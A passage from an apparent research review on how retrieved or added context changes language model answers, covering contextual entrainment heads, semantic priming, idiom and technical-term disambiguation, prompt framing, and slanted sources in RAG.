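Context words typically start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and context can multiply it by 10 to 100. That sounds dramatic, but a word that goes from 0.008% to 0.25% is still very unlikely to be the answer. Entrainment matters most when the word was already a plausible candidate. If the other logits stay fixed, adding $\delta$ to the logit of a token with probability $p$ gives it the new probability

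$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

Adding 3 multiplies the token's odds by $e^3$, or about 20. A token at 0.1% rises to about 2%, while a token at 30% rises to about 90%. This may be why plausible misprimes misled BERT more than random ones. (In practice the other logits move too. Related context raised the right answer's logit by 0.75 in this model, and the other two kinds lowered it by about 1.2.)

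False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before a question about which continent Greece is on, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". The false statement isn't about Greece, so the effect wasn't just a response to false evidence about the question. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment is mechanical, since it happens with random words, but that meaning affects its strength. They don't establish why falsehood strengthens it.

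Context sometimes helped. Llama 3.1 8B's top guesses for continuing "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia was added before the prompt, the top guesses became "Spanish", "Spain" and the first part of "Castilian". The added sentence didn't contain the answer, but it made the literal reading of the prompt more likely.

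Across all the questions about national languages, related context raised the probability of the right answer from 23% to 56%. Irrelevant facts raised it by the same amount, while random words lowered it slightly. So the topic of the extra sentence may not have mattered much, and any plain factual statement might have been enough to make a poetic ending less likely. This is the clearest case in the study of context changing how a model interprets a question.

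### Entrainment and sequence copying

Some attention heads copy from the context. An induction head, for example, completes a sequence that occurred earlier. If A was followed by B and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. When the context contains the meaningless string "Category 40 ids node struction" and "Category 40 ids node" appears again later, "struction" becomes the most likely next token.

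Entrainment doesn't require such a trigger. The logit of "Promotion" rises even though nothing comes before the word that the question about mangoes could repeat. Induction heads also copy largely regardless of meaning, whereas entrainment is stronger after false statements. However, the distinction isn't settled. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, treat the effect of random words as consistent with induction heads.

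Both effects could operate in RAG, because answers often reuse a passage's phrasing. The constructed passage contains "We strengthened the findings by cross-validation". If an answer begins "They strengthened the findings by", it repeats the words before "cross-validation", so induction heads would raise that term's probability beyond any increase from entrainment.

### Finding the heads responsible

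Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. Ablating them one at a time can miss heads that work together, and there are far too many combinations to try. Niu and colleagues instead used differentiable masking, which lets gradient descent choose the combination. Gradient descent is the method that trains the model itself, by making many small adjustments that each reduce an error score. The search works as follows:

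1. Each head gets a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. A 0 removes the head's contribution to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of the model adds its results.
2. Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that has only two positions, so each switch gets an adjustable score. The program adds random noise to the score, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and rounds it to set the switch. To work out how the score should change, the program uses the value from before rounding.
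3. The program adjusts all the scores to reduce a loss, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. With $\ell$ for logits, $q_i$ for the probability that head $i$ is off and $|H|$ for the number of heads, the loss is in essence

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\text{context word}) - \ell(\text{right answer}) + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_i q_i$$

4. The first two terms reward switch settings that favour the right answer over the context word. The last term is a charge for every ablated head, and $\lambda$ sets its size, so heads that contribute little stay on.
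5. The program learns the scores from 80% of the facts in a relation, uses another 10% to choose the best version, and tests that version on the remaining 10%.

For countries and capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Before these heads were ablated, context raised the logit of the wrong capital in the test questions from 8.75 to 12.99. With them ablated, it rose only from 7.87 to 8.01. In one example, the context falsely gave Moscow as the capital of Germany, and the question was about the capital of Nigeria. Ablation moved "Berlin" from the model's second most likely answer to its 53rd, and "Moscow" from its fourth to its 68th.

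The right capital had an average rank of 1.00 in every condition, with or without context and with or without ablation. The heads did pull the model towards the wrong capital, but on these questions the pull was too weak to change its first choice.

The other relations needed between 30 and 110 heads. Niu and colleagues repeated the search for capitals five times and got sets of 60 to 96 heads. Any two sets shared between 32% and 55% of the heads that appeared in either, compared with 3% to 5% expected by chance. The search therefore finds more than chance overlap but not a unique mechanism, and other heads may be able to take over when the selected ones are off.

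Ablating the heads for capitals seemed to do little harm to the model's other abilities. On most other relations, the right answer was still among its top three about as often as before. The model lost at most 3 percentage points on spelling correction and translation, and nothing on two-digit addition. Its first-choice accuracy changed more, falling from 72.0% to 54.5% on which country a landmark is in and rising from 37.0% to 60.3% on national languages. Niu and colleagues set this measure aside as unstable because some questions have several right answers (an apple can be red or green). That objection is fair for such questions, but it applies less to landmarks, which are rarely in more than one country.

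### Does each relation have its own heads?

The searches found different heads for different relations, and Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. If so, entrainment would be harder to reduce in RAG, since a single passage can mention places, people, dates and methods.

In October 2026, Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, reached a different conclusion. They tested 19 types of relation in four families: associations (such as countries and capitals), attributes, parts and wholes, and categories. Their prompts put a true fact before a parallel question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They measured the margin between the right answer and the context word:

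$$M(x) = \ell(\text{right answer} \mid x) - \ell(\text{context word} \mid x)$$

The drop $D$ is the margin without the context minus the margin with it. If $M_S$ is the margin after ablating a set of heads $S$, recovery is the part of the drop that the ablation restores:

$$R_S = \frac{M_S(x_{\text{context}}) - M(x_{\text{context}})}{D}$$

Suppose the margin is 6 without the context and 2 with it, so $D = 4$. If ablation brings the margin with the context back up to 5, recovery is $3/4$, or 0.75. Zheng and Shi counted only cases where the model originally favoured the right answer and the context lowered the margin by at least 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, that left 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts. Each set contained 80 heads, just under 8% of the total:

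| Heads ablated | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Shared (from a search over all relations together) | 1.46 |
| Specific to the relation | 1.40 |
| Specific to the family | 1.31 |
| Specific to the family, leaving out shared heads | 0.96 |
| Random | −0.09 |

The shared heads did slightly better than heads chosen for the relation itself, and 75 of the 80 also appeared in at least one relation-specific search. But heads chosen for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in the same family, and worst on those in different families. So the model seems to use a common core of heads, plus others that depend on the relation. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

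A recovery of 1.46 means that ablation pushed the margin well past its value without any context, so ablation must do more than cancel the context's effect. In a gentler test on 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi didn't ablate the heads but replaced the heads' outputs at the answer position with those from the prompt without context. This restored 60% of the lost margin, which is probably a better estimate of how much of the effect passes through the shared heads. Some of these heads may also be induction heads, because the prompts repeat phrases such as "The capital of".

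Ablating relation-specific heads hurt accuracy more than ablating the shared heads. On separate questions without distracting context, the intact model had the right answer in its top three 82.9% of the time. This rate was 84.1% after ablating the shared heads and averaged 78.5% after ablating relation-specific sets. Ablating the heads for capitals lowered the rate on questions about which constellation a star belongs to from 85.6% to 41.7%. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search within one relation also picks up heads that the model uses to recall facts, and that searching over many relations filters these out.

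Ablating the shared heads also hurt performance. On a set of harder tasks, such as learning an invented mapping from examples in the prompt, the right answer was in the top ten 66.9% of the time before ablation and 61.0% afterwards, though first-choice accuracy didn't change. This is the more worrying loss for RAG, because a reader model has to use its context.

### Whole sentences

Both of these studies looked at one token at a time. In June 2026, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to sentences and to 26 models from seven families. They calculated how much more likely a model is to answer with the context sentence $c$ when that sentence comes before the question $q$:

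$$E = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\Big[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, $c_i$ is the $i$-th token, and $c_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. Averaging over the tokens keeps sentences from scoring higher just because they are long. In six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the average was 2.02. If the logarithms are natural, context made each token about 7.5 times as likely on average. Some of this increase must come from ordinary sequence copying, because after the first few words, the rest of the sentence repeats a sequence from the prompt.

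Liu and Chu also found heads that matter across relations. They searched 16 relations separately and kept the heads that at least half of the searches had switched off, which were 2–4% of each model's heads. Ablating these shared heads lowered the average from 2.02 to 1.11, while ablating the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Ablating the relation's own heads nearly eliminated the effect, lowering the average to 0.05. In Zheng and Shi's experiments, by contrast, shared heads did at least as well as specific ones. One likely reason is that Zheng and Shi ablated more shared heads and chose them in a joint search.

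The accuracy losses followed the same order as in the October study. Without context, average accuracy was 77.5%. Ablating the shared heads lowered it by 2.3 points, and ablating the relation's own heads lowered it by 6.8. The effect of ablating the shared heads varied between models, and the base version of Gemma 2 lost 8.7 points. With a distracting fact in the prompt, ablating the shared heads raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5%.

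Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely, which shows whether these changes in probability affect what a model writes. A true but unhelpful fact, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, cut the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.4% to 44.7%. The instruction-tuned version fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%, and the instruction-tuned Mistral didn't fall at all. RAG systems normally use instruction-tuned models, so the base models give an exaggerated picture of the risk. (Instruction tuning had the opposite effect on semantic leakage in most Llama models.)

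### Does entrainment fade as models grow?

Liu and Chu found weaker entrainment in the larger models they tested. Among the Qwen3 models, for example, the sentence-level score fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. The decline was modest, since context still made each token about 28 times as likely in the largest model, compared with about 50 times in the smallest.

The trend also depends on the kind of context. Kukreja and colleagues measured the logits of single words in two older model families. In Cerebras-GPT, the context word's logit rose by these amounts:

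| Context | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about the question's subject | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Pythia, the other model family, showed the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from the context and at filtering out content that conflicts with what the model learned in training. When the context is a random word, there is no conflicting content to filter out.

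Arbitrary words in the prompt are no more likely to displace the right answer in larger models, even though larger models have been described as worse at ignoring them. With a random word in the prompt, the right answer's lead over that word grew from 5.5 logits in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 8.2 in the largest, because the largest model already favored the right answer more strongly without the random word.

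For false statements, the effect changed in opposite directions in the two studies as model size increased. It fell by three quarters in Cerebras-GPT but rose slightly in Liu and Chu's newer models. Unlike Niu and colleagues, both studies used statements about the subject of the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich". They used different models and measures, and either could explain the disagreement.

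In the leakage experiments, by contrast, the smallest models were the least affected. Larger models can show both weaker entrainment and stronger leakage because entrainment concerns words in the prompt, whereas the leakage that Gonen and colleagues describe often brings in words that aren't in the prompt, such as "eucalyptus".

Liu and Chu's results show both trends in the same models. They used opinion statements based on the World Values Survey, an international survey. They gave the models a statement, such as one about immigrant neighbours, and measured the probability of the opposite opinion on the same subject, which was not in the prompt. The context raised the opposite opinion's mean log-probability by about 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. A supportive statement on one topic also made a supportive answer about another topic slightly more likely. In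 Qwen3, this effect grew from 0.06 to 0.27.

Liu and Chu think larger models are better at picking up topic and style and rely less on repeating tokens, but they didn't look inside the models to check. If they are right, semantic priming could become stronger as entrainment becomes weaker, and a test that only counts repeated words would miss the change. Some of the increase in priming is surely appropriate, though, since a passage about immigration should make sentences about immigration more likely.

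### From repeated words to related ones

The strongest evidence on related words comes from Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*. They gave models prompts such as "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was". Llama 3 8B answered "French" to the question alone. When the irrelevant sentence about Honda came first, it answered "Japanese", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt.

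Cheng and colleagues propose that the model combines the class of answer the question requires, here a language, with a feature from the context, here Honda's link to Japan. The same sentence can therefore lead to different errors depending on the question. Before a question about a place, the Honda sentence would favour "Japan".

One experiment paired 27,600 questions with 3,900 irrelevant contexts each, or about 106 million prompts per model. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed. Many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so most of the effect doesn't show up in accuracy.

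The researchers then selected answers that ranked in the model's top three with the context but outside its top ten without it. They checked 500 of these by hand and found that 71% both belonged to the right class and used an identifiable feature of the context.

Converting the model's internal state at each layer into scores for possible next tokens shows how the answer develops. In Llama 3 8B's early layers, words for the class, such as "languages", scored highest. Scores for specific answers rose in the middle layers, and the competition between "French" and "Japanese" was mostly decided between layers 17 and 24 of 32. Both answers were active even when the one based on the question won.

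Cheng and colleagues added noise to the words of the context or the question, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to find where each answer came from. Information from the question reached later positions starting at about layer 8, while information from the context reached the answer's position starting at about layer 17.

Blocking attention to the context at layers 17 and 24 switched 465 of 1,000 context-based answers to question-based ones. The average probability of the context-based answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, while that of the question-based answer rose from 8.6% to 14.8%. Blocking attention at two random layers had a much smaller effect. More than half the answers didn't switch, so these two layers matter but aren't the only route by which the context affects the answer.

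Llama 3 70B was about as susceptible to the context as the smaller 8B version. The context-based answer came first in about 24% of cases with the 70B model and 25% with the 8B model.

This is much closer to priming than entrainment is. An answer about held-out data could arise in a similar way. The answer has to be a method of making findings reliable, words like "coder" and "labels" are linked to machine learning, and "testing on held-out data" fits both. But the experiment used simple classes, such as languages and places. It also used base models, which often lacked the answer, whereas a good retrieved passage would supply it.

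It is also unclear whether entrainment heads are part of this process. Cheng and colleagues blocked whole layers and left individual heads for later work. The heads that Niu and colleagues found might carry only a word's identity, or its associations as well. Researchers could test this by ablating the shared entrainment heads and checking whether "Japanese" still beats "French".

Entrainment might also prime the answer indirectly. It makes the model more likely to write "cross-validation" in its answer, and the text that most often follows that term is about statistics. The associations would then come from the answer's own text, without any direct effect of the passage on "held-out". This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it, because they measure a single next token or the probability of a fixed sentence, not how a copied term affects the sentences that follow.

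### What retrieved documents change

Unlike the experiments above, *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) used retrieval. Yeh and Li took questions from four datasets, retrieved 20 documents for each question, and sorted the documents into relevant ones and distracting ones (similar in topic but without the answer). They also used random documents retrieved for other questions. The reader models were Gemma 3 27B, a Llama 4 model and Qwen3-Next 80B. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state at the last token, which is the list of numbers from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. They plotted these states in two dimensions to compare them.

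Random documents moved the hidden state furthest from where it was with no document, and the models often declined to answer. With a random document, the instruction-tuned Gemma declined 97.6% of the trivia questions it could answer without one. The base version still correctly answered 89.4% of the questions it could answer without a document. Relevant documents barely moved the hidden state, and Yeh and Li conclude that these documents mostly confirm information already stored in the model.

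That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the answers, which can change a lot even when the hidden state moves only a little on the plot. A relevant document moved the instruction-tuned Gemma's hidden state little, yet the model then correctly answered 65.2% of the questions it had got wrong without retrieval. Adding three distracting documents to the relevant one barely moved the state, but accuracy on these questions fell to 57.1%.

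The layers give a better clue to how priming could affect the answer. In the Llama 4 model, states for random documents separated from the rest by about layer 23. States for relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely. If a model has trouble distinguishing a useful document from one that merely resembles it, a misleading word inside a useful document should be even harder to isolate. This is only an inference, since Yeh and Li varied whole documents, not single words.

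The last token of the prompt may also be too early to detect a misframed answer, because the model has not written anything yet. An answer about the interview study could begin "The researchers ensured reliability by" whether it went on to describe incident records or held-out data, so the hidden state before the first word might hardly differ between the two answers.

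## Why does a term's usual meaning win over the evidence?

Current models usually adopt an unusual meaning when a passage makes it clear. The usual meaning tends to win when the text the model reads lacks the clarifying evidence. More puzzlingly, it sometimes wins even when the evidence is there and the model can report it correctly.

### Where the default comes from

A word's default meaning seems to reflect how often each of its meanings occurs in the training text. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) studied "may" and "must" in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*. "Alex must be at school", for example, can mean that Alex has to be there or that the speaker infers that Alex is there. In mostly written American English, about 84% of uses of "must" express obligation or something similar, and 83% of uses of "may" express possibility rather than permission.

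Başar and colleagues compared a model's internal representation of "must" or "may" with the average representation of each of the word's senses to see which was closer. In Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the correct sense was closer for 98% of the "must" sentences about obligation but only 19% of those about inference, when the sentences had no surrounding context. For "may", the correct sense was closer for 99% of the possibility sentences and 27% of the permission ones.

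In recorded conversations with young children, adding up to five earlier utterances raised Pythia's accuracy on the inferential "must" from 58% to 77%. When a carefully written sentence before the target made the meaning clear, accuracy was at least 90% for both senses of both words.

RoBERTa, a much smaller model, was right 87–99% of the time on the sentences without context. One likely reason is that RoBERTa's representation of a word also draws on the words after it, while Pythia's draws only on the words before it. Reader models generally work like Pythia. In the constructed interview passage, "against the sites' incident records" comes after "cross-validation", so it can't change how a reader model represents the term at that point, and the model has to correct its interpretation at later positions.

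*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines when an idiom's usual meaning appears inside small Llama and Qwen models. The test used sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which might continue with "old" if he dies or "angry" if he kicks a container. Disabling parts of the first few layers made the figurative continuations less likely and the literal ones more likely, so the models seem to retrieve the idiom's usual meaning early. When an earlier sentence supported the literal meaning, the early layers suppressed the figurative one and later attention layers refined the result. Both meanings stayed available until the final prediction.

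The difference between two senses of a word can also be hard to see in a model's internal states. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the same word in two contexts, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device. The word's internal states differed most in the middle layers and became more alike in the late ones, but the next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. Swapping late-layer states between the two contexts changed the predictions, so the small remaining differences mattered. This might explain why relevant documents barely moved the hidden states that Yeh and Li plotted, yet changed many of the answers.

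### Testing the default against distant evidence

In September 2026, He, Villavicencio and colleagues tested in *MWE-ECL* (Multiword Expression Effective Context Length) whether a model that can recall a piece of context also uses it to interpret a familiar expression. One item ends with the sentence "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans." The model has to choose whether Riley revealed confidential information or spilled actual beans.

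The prompt opens with a scene that settles what the sentence about Riley means. One version describes a warehouse that stores sacks of kidney beans, black beans and lentils. The other describes a team guarding secret plans for a product launch, with no food nearby. Between the scene and the sentence about Riley, there are zero to about 128,000 tokens of neutral administrative text.

Each item has three matched prompts:

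- **Default:** a note with no useful background replaces the scene, and the model says what Riley did.
- **Recall:** the scene is present, and the model identifies it.
- **Interpretation:** the scene is present, and the model says what Riley did.

The override rate measures how often the scene corrects a wrong default:

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{\text{wrong defaults that the scene corrects}}{\text{all wrong defaults}}$$

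Suppose a model's default is wrong on 40 of 80 items, and adding the scene corrects 32 of them. The override rate is $32/40 = 0.8$. If the model also gets the other 40 items right, its overall accuracy is $72/80$, or 90%. Accuracy is higher than the override rate because it includes the 40 items where the default was already right and the model didn't need the scene.

A default that is wrong half the time is realistic here. Each expression appears once with a literal scene and once with a figurative one, and the models nearly always defaulted to the figurative meaning. He and colleagues tested 25 English expressions at seven lengths, which gave 350 items per model:

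| Model | Wrong defaults | Recall on those items | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 174 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GLM-4.7 | 171 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GLM-5.1 | 174 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 170 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 178 | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 180 | 1.000 | 0.911 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 177 | 0.994 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 175 | 0.989 | 0.806 |

Recall was almost perfect, at 0.989–1.000, while override rates ranged from 0.806 to 1.000. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest gap between the two, 0.183 (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.295), and it was the only gap that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models.

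Most errors occurred when the meaning a model chose by default, without the scene, was wrong. After the scene was added, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to correct 34 of its 175 wrong defaults, but changed only 4 of its 175 right ones to a wrong answer. Across all the models, "cold feet" caused the most errors, 19. In all 19 cases, the model correctly identified the literal scene when asked about it, but still chose the figurative meaning.

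Separating the scene from the expression seems to make models less likely to correct a wrong default. With no filler, six of the eight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, corrected every wrong default. With 512 tokens of filler, a few hundred words, DeepSeek V4 Pro's override rate was 0.846. It was 0.680 at 32,000 tokens and 0.792 at 128,000, so the decline wasn't steady. In RAG, the words that clarify a term are often in the same passage as the term, but they may be several passages away.

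The three models with perfect override rates were also the only ones that ran with their providers' default reasoning settings. He et al. switched extended reasoning off for the other five. Reasoning before answering may therefore help, but they didn't test this. The perfect scores also didn't carry over to 60 new cases, where GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 both had override rates of about 0.88. Nobody had checked the answers to those cases by hand.

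Recall and interpretation were tested in separate calls, so a model might have recalled the scene in one call and overlooked it in the other. He and colleagues checked this by putting both questions in a single prompt for three models. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified every scene but interpreted only 90–92% of the expressions correctly. It made about as many errors when the recall question came first, so it sometimes chose the secret even after naming the warehouse. MiniMax-M3 had a smaller gap, with 96–100% recall and 92–94% correct interpretations, while GLM-5.1 got everything right. This check measured accuracy rather than override, because a model's default interpretation can't be measured with a prompt that contains the scene.

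### Misleading words nearby

In the part of the study closest to priming, cues that favoured the wrong meaning replaced the neutral filler. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, 16 such cues lowered accuracy on the default prompt by 37.8 percentage points. When the scene was present and the model had recalled it correctly, the cues lowered the accuracy of its interpretations by only 9.9 points, and they hardly changed recall.

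So the surrounding words had a large effect when nothing else settled the meaning, and a much smaller effect when the scene settled it. This fits the earlier finding that associations affected BERT less when the sentence was informative. Six other models varied more, with accuracy changing by −38 to +2 points on the default prompt and −8 to +2 points on the interpretation prompt. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cues also lowered recall by 14 points, so they may have obscured the scene as well as competing with it.

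MWE-ECL doesn't measure how often RAG answers go wrong. It uses idioms with strong default meanings, and it has no search step, so the right context is always in the prompt. The scenes are also unusually clear, and the model was instructed to use the whole document. Under these conditions, most attempts to override the default meaning succeeded.

The two answer choices probably made the task easier too, because they showed that another meaning existed. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) found in *WiC is Not WSD* that listing a word's possible senses helped models judge whether two sentences used it in the same sense. RAG prompts rarely include such a list. When the user asks how the researchers checked their findings, nothing in the question indicates that "cross-validation" is ambiguous.

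### Technical terms with several meanings

"Cross-validation" has at least one other established technical meaning. The FDA's *Bioanalytical Method Validation* (2018), guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends "partial or cross validation" when a company changes a validated method for measuring a drug in blood or tissue. Fjording, Goodman and Briscoe (2024), in *Cross-validation of pharmacokinetic assays post-ICH M10 is not a pass/fail criterion*, describe cross-validation as a way to ensure that data from different methods or laboratories are comparable. The interview study uses the word in a sense closer to this than to the statistical meaning, since it also compares two sources of data.

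Two things besides a strong default sense make a loosely used specialist term easy to misread. The writer may not define it because the intended meaning seems obvious, and the two meanings can be close enough that the wrong one doesn't look out of place. Both kinds of cross-validation, for example, are ways of checking results, whereas spilling actual beans makes no sense at a secretive product launch.

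Human readers also have trouble with this. Experts interviewed for *Beyond Text* (2025) described terms whose meanings had changed over time and fields that used different words for very similar things.

In November 2026, Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, measured what happens when a document gives a familiar word a special meaning and the model doesn't see the definition. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked multiple-choice questions that depended on the terms' meanings. These are the error rates without the definitions:

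| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Familiar words with new meanings caused more errors than invented words, which have no usual meaning to mislead the model. In 44% of the cases where DeepSeek V4 Flash got a question about a redefined common word wrong, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

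Wu and Xiao found the same kind of error in real contracts. One distribution agreement defined "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. A separate clause required the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra gave the wrong answer about whether the distributor had to report a similar name that wasn't on the list. In their retrieval tests on contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of retrieved passages included the relevant definition. Models wrote most of the questions and answer keys, and a review found faulty items, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

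In such cases the usual meaning wins because the evidence was missing from the prompt, not because the model ignored it. When the prompt does state a new meaning, the strongest models nearly always use it. On 1,244 questions written by people, GPT-6 Astra used the stated meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time, so an explicit definition doesn't guarantee the right interpretation in every model.

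Context often settles a technical term's meaning without any definition. The explanation tool *Aynaz* uses a model with only 4 billion parameters, yet it correctly explained both uses of a term in 131 of 135 pairs of documents from different fields. Its few errors include "cell" in a study of infected host cells, which it explained as a form of the bacterium infecting them. It also explained a "positive" economic shock as a beneficial one, when the document meant one that raised prices. (The model that graded the answers changed its verdict on this one when its server setup changed.)

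These are good results for such a small model, but the tool prompts the model directly for a word's meaning in the document. A RAG user asks about the study, and the model has to interpret the term while answering. Results on the recall and interpretation prompts in MWE-ECL suggest that models can do well on direct questions about the context but worse when they have to apply it.

Models may also not know technical definitions well. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) studied standardised terms using statements they had falsified by replacing key terms or removing critical information. They found the models' understanding unreliable, as the title indicates. A model's default sense of a term can therefore be wrong even in the field that sense comes from.

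### How wording changes what a model looks for

A model can also interpret every word correctly and still give an answer with the wrong emphasis. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, from December 2025, distinguishes three ways a prompt can cause this. Frame activation makes one relation more prominent as the basis for a judgement. Salience control emphasizes some of the information over the rest. Construal selection changes what kind of task the model takes the input to be.

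In the experiment on frames, models had to label the second sentence in each pair as following from the first, contradicting it, or neutral (neither). Only one line of the instructions changed between versions. For example, that line told the model to focus on whether the first sentence contained information that made the second false in the contradiction version, and on whether the first left the matter open in the uncertainty version.

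| Model | Pairs whose label changed with the wording | Contradictions recognised, plain → contradiction wording | Neutral pairs recognised, plain → uncertainty wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 57.0% | 28.9% → 44.6% | 22.2% → 52.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.4% | 80.7% → 97.0% | 89.2% → 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0% | 18.7% → 45.2% | 77.2% → 96.4% |

These are large shifts for one changed line, but some of the apparent improvement comes from the model using the suggested label more often. With the uncertainty wording, Qwen3 recognised only 53.6% of contradictions, down from 80.7%. Wording that focused on whether the second sentence followed from the first had much less effect on Qwen3 and Mistral, perhaps because they already recognised most of the pairs where it did.

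In the salience experiment, models checked claims against a fixed set of evidence sentences. When instructed to focus on evidence that could refute the claim, Mistral recognised 29.9% of the refuted claims, up from 10.8%, but only 37.7% of the supported claims, down from 70.7%. It also chose more irrelevant sentences as evidence. Qwen3's results changed much less.

The construal experiment used questions that required combining several facts. Its instructions presented the task as answering directly, finding supporting facts first, linking facts, or making a comparison. The effects were weaker and less consistent. Qwen3's score for overlap with the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.724 to 0.666 when the instructions presented every question as a comparison. Mistral's score never changed by more than 0.013.

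All three models are small, and each frame had only one wording, so some of the effect may come from the particular phrases used. A more basic limit for RAG is that the frames were instructions, which a model is supposed to follow. The experiments show that framing can change a judgement while the evidence stays the same, but not that a noun inside the evidence can do so.

### What the experiments predict for "cross-validation"

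The MWE-ECL method could be adapted to the interview passage. The default prompt would say only that the researchers used cross-validation, then ask what they did. The recall prompt would ask what the researchers compared the interviews with, and the interpretation prompt would ask how they made sure the findings were reliable.

If the results for idioms carry over, the default answer will be about held-out data, and nearly every model will recall the incident records. Most will also interpret the passage correctly, because the clarifying words are in the same sentence as the term. Nearly all the remaining errors should favour the statistical meaning. They could be more common than the idiom results suggest, because the two meanings of "cross-validation" are close.

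"Coder" and "labels" should mislead the reader model most when the clarifying words are missing, which could easily happen at a chunk boundary. If one chunk ended at "by cross-validation" and the search step didn't retrieve the next, the model would have only its default sense of the words and the surrounding vocabulary to go on, with no mention of incident records.

The frame experiments suggest a subtler error, in which an answer could correctly mention the incident records but present the comparison as a test of whether the findings would generalise. A two-choice test might mark that answer as correct despite its wrong emphasis. The experiments also suggest that the user's own wording matters. A question like "How did the researchers validate their model?" would probably push the answer towards statistics more strongly than the word in the passage does, and might do so even if the passage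 used "cross-checking" instead.

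## Does the wording of retrieved passages change the answer?

A retrieved passage can change a model's answer, but showing that its wording caused the change is much harder. Texts that differ in tone usually also make different claims, and repeating a source's false claim isn't priming. The interpretation of each experiment below therefore depends on what differed between the texts the models read.

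### Slanted articles about COVID-19 treatments

In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) tested whether a RAG system passes on the slant of its sources. They collected 1,117 academic articles from 2020 to 2022. About a tenth promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed accepted medical standards.

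To find the slant, they used lexical multidimensional analysis, a method from linguistics that looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. It works as follows:

1. The researchers compare the two sets of articles to find words that are unusually common in one of them. They found 553 such keywords in the controversial articles and 1,345 in the others.
2. They look for words that often occur within four words of a keyword, and score each pair with a measure called LogDice:

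$$\text{LogDice} = 14 + \log_2 \frac{2 f_{xy}}{f_x + f_y}$$

Here $f_{xy}$ is how often the two words occur together, and $f_x$ and $f_y$ are how often each occurs overall. The minimum score was 7. Two words that each occur 1,000 times reach that score if they occur together about eight times. The analysis used the top 500 pairs from each set.

3. They record which of the 1,000 pairs each article contains. Factor analysis, a statistical method, then finds groups of pairs that tend to appear in the same articles.
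4. A specialist reads the articles that score highest and lowest on each factor, and describes what they have in common.

This gave five factors, and the study used three of them as its "dimensions", each with two poles. Articles that contain one pole's word pairs usually lack the other's, so the poles needn't be opposite opinions. For example, Dimension 1 contrasts articles that promote disputed drugs with articles about mental health in the pandemic.

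Salari and colleagues then asked four models questions on 18 topics, with and without retrieved text. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B, all now several generations old. The researchers controlled the slant of the retrieved text by limiting the search to articles typical of one pole.

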